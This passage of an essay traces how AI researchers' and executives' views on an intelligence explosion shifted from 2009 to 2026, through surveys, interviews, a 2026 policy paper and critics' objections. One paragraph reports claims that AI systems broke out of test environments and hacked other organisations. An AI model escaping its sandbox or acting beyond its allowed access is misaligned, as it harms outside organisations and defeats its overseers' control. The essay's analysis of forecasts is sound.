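Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's other chair, thought that opinion had shifted within five years. In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the panel favoured careful study but saw no great urgency, and found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, by his account, "a good fraction" of AI researchers thought that progress was speeding up dramatically.

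His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Stanley, the car that won a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, drove "blind", as he put it. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to fifty years of other techniques.

Selman also credited deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that the field had not expected this and many researchers had given up on neural networks. His other reasons were data from many volunteers and workers, big engineering teams, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

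These are good reasons to expect human-level AI sooner, but they provide little evidence about whether machines that design machines would keep finding large improvements, the part of Good's argument that most needed support. The surprise about deep learning is still a reason to give less weight to the panel's scepticism, since its members had judged the pace of AI just before that pace changed.

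Selman was not sure the change would last. He doubted whether machines could understand a sentence such as "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader must work out what was made of Styrofoam. Language models now answer such questions easily.

### Asking researchers about the argument itself

Three surveys have asked AI researchers how likely they find a version of the explosion argument to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

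*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the 2016 survey. Of those who answered, 12% called the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half therefore gave it at least a roughly even chance, although the most common answer was "quite unlikely".

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in 2023 and compared the median answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). "Human-level AI" here means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

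| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The researchers' answers about the argument hardly changed in seven years, but they came to expect human-level AI sooner. Their combined forecast gave it an even chance by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third. The thirteen-year change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, while the median opinion of the argument stayed in the same band. That band is twenty points wide, so it could hide a small shift in opinion but not a large one.

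The argument may have been easier to accept because it was worded as a claim that feedback "could" make progress ten times faster. Someone who gives this a 20% chance of happening can still agree that it could. This may be why the median respondent gave the argument about even odds of being correct but put the chance of explosive progress within two years at only 20%.

The 2023 survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues. Its 2,778 respondents were 15% of those contacted, and only 299 of them answered the question about the argument. Respondents' answers to other questions depended heavily on wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at lower cost by 2047 when asked about every *task*, but only by 2116 when asked about every *occupation*.

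AI researchers are not reliable forecasters either, and some of their biggest errors have underestimated progress. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but it took about three. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

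AAAI asked its members about the field's future again for a report in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI 2025). Horvitz, Selman and Tambe, who had led parts of the 2009 study, served on the new panel. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Among those who answered questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. These figures record opinion at about the start of 2025, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or led a quarter of Anthropic's research, so they are poor evidence of what the same people think now. They also concern only how to reach human-level AI. Someone could doubt that scaling would get there and still expect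 an intelligence explosion if any method did.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 must have been both worried about automation and doubtful that it would lead to explosive growth.

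Field and colleagues' sample can't show how common these views are. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through personal contacts and recommendations. They were unlikely to invite someone who had never thought about the subject.

### Horvitz in 2009 and 2026

Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, put his name to both the AAAI panel's summary and the 2026 GovAI paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper supplies much of what the summary lacked: a definition of an intelligence explosion, evidence, a model, and a list of four things that could prevent one. It does not fully meet the panel's request for a better definition, since making the term precise, according to a note in the paper, "is tricky and remains an area for future work".

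The two documents contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The AAAI summary reported scepticism, which leaves room for a small chance. In the 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues say that an explosion is possible, and Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they considered one far from certain. Horvitz was also summarising other people's views in 2009, so the documents can't show how much his own estimate has changed. The advice has clearly changed. Some of the 2009 panel wanted to calm the public, whereas Chan and colleagues want the highest levels of government to treat preparation as urgent.

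The 2026 paper has 22 authors, who come from a wider range of fields than the AAAI panel did. They include Hinton and Bengio, who helped to found deep learning; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; the philosopher Hilary Greaves; and specialists in economics, law and policy. Two others, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had argued for years that automated research might cause an intelligence explosion, while nobody on the 2009 panel was known for arguing this.

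At least five of the authors work for companies that build AI. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and his university as affiliations, and Horvitz is at Microsoft. The paper lists Dawn Song only under the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan reports that Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Song's job at Meta is still relevant to judging the paper.

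People who sign a joint paper already agree with it, so the list of authors doesn't show how many of their colleagues do. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part, though his absence alone doesn't show what he thinks of the paper.

Others have disagreed in detail. Naam, Garicano and Imas raised economic doubts, and Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, doubts that machines can supply the ideas. He argues that AI systems pursue objectives that people set, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or genetics. He also compares self-improving AI to artificial life. Chemists have made many components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another, and he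 thinks the same gap separates today's partial self-improvement from a process that continues without people.

It is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to make discoveries on the scale of calculus, but an intelligence explosion might not need many of those. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, in which persistence uncovers many easy gains. If he is right, ordinary engineering could speed up progress a good deal before anyone needed a new paradigm. Klainerman expects major improvements that need new ideas to remain human work "for the foreseeable future". Researchers could test his prediction by recording who or what proposed each large improvement.

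The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He also argues that any intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a later model will surpass people in the same sense. This answers the first objection better than the second, because even a very intelligent machine would have to wait for its experiments to finish, which could slow an intelligence explosion considerably.

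Some of the disagreement is about how to describe facts that both sides accept. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, some observers see AI's help with AI research as the first stage of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also made programmers much faster.

### Executives declare the singularity

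The heads of AI companies have made bolder claims with less support. In February 2025, Musk, who founded xAI, wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". That summer, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Musk said the singularity had arrived, and Altman agreed a few weeks later.

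An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so the metaphor suggests that people can no longer stop the process. It leaves unclear what is accelerating and how anyone could check. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rightly complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. Hassabis's foothills metaphor is the most modest because it implies that the singularity is still ahead.

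Chan and colleagues are much more careful. They write that the gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems were probably approaching it. OpenAI's chief scientist signed this statement fifteen months after its chief executive, Altman, announced that the take-off was under way. The two men may have meant different things, but it is hard to tell because Altman gave no definition.

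Marcus also objected that people could still switch AI off, that some companies had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people, and that AI could not do everything an expert can. The first is an objection to the claim that we have lost control, but progress could accelerate even if people could still switch AI off. The last is more relevant to Good's argument. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks for a truly general AI, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus also said that if our descendants call any single moment the singularity, it would not come in this decade, a prediction readers can check when the decade ends.

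In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, objected to Musk's evidence that AI systems had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Crowcroft blamed careless engineers who had not isolated the systems properly. He is right that such an escape isn't evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating. But he accepted that AI was slowly beginning to produce most of the improvements in AI, and said that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. That comparison doesn't settle what would happen if the tools did most of the work, because people did almost all the work of improving flint tools.

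Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI speculative and "made up". As quoted in The Week, he gave no reason that anyone could check. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because the systems do not keep learning from experience.

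In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving." He also warned that people might lose control of it, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that politicians took the post as a reason to restrain AI companies. Both the warning and the political response would be unusual for an advertisement.

### Evidence, money and a different set of experts

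Better evidence explains a good deal of the change. Researchers moved their predicted dates earlier after advances in computer vision and again after advances in conversational AI, as we would expect if they were responding to results. Selman described this happening to people already in the field. But in 2016, half the researchers already gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right, based on its reasoning. Evidence about the feedback loop itself came later, mostly in 2026, so it can't explain their view.

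Commercial interest better explains the executives' declarations, which were vague and public and came from people who need investors to believe that AI will soon be enormously valuable. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed said that this pressure leads the laboratories to exaggerate. Lermen (2026) likewise advises readers to keep this pressure in mind when they consider forecasts by Pachocki and Clark, who co-wrote the 2026 paper. Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. These forecasts at least have dates, so Pachocki and Clark stand to lose some credibility if they are wrong.

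Financial self-interest is a weaker explanation for the warnings. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider mandatory reporting, outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve, all of which would burden the companies. Large companies can benefit from rules that hurt smaller rivals, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could slow everyone except a favoured company. But Klainerman describes how Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher working at Anthropic, publicly accused AI companies of risking human extinction and colleagues at Anthropic backed the warning, which was unlikely to attract customers.

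The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* concedes that companies have an incentive to create hype, but replies that Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for those companies, both expect superintelligence in as little as five years. This is a reasonable reply, although the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and depends on people taking those dangers seriously.

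Critics have interests as well. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would lose a lot of money if AI development paused. Marcus has spent years telling the public that AI is overrated, and being wrong would embarrass him. Klainerman worries that predictions of superhuman AI are demoralising young mathematicians, and he proposes a new academic consortium to give his profession better tools. University researchers told Field and colleagues that their peers reward criticism, and that someone who talks about an intelligence explosion may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An academic who privately takes the idea seriously therefore has a reason to keep quiet, just as an employee of an AI company may have a reason to sound impressed. None of these interests makes an argument, or Klainerman's question about calculus, any worse.

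The people who count as experts have also changed. The 2009 panel consisted mainly of professors, but a few companies now own the most advanced systems, and journalists ask the people who build them. Field and colleagues found that researchers at those companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that they had watched one objection after another fail, which is evidence that outsiders lack. But some of them also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so part of the gap existed before those researchers joined.

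The field has also grown so quickly that many of today's experts joined it after the panel met. Respondents to the 2023 survey had typically spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. The average opinion could therefore have changed since 2009 without many individuals changing their minds, because newcomers could have brought different views.

Someone could separate these explanations by asking the 2016 respondents the same question again and recording who now works for an AI company. If those who stayed at universities have changed their views as much as those who left, neither money nor new recruits can be the main reason.
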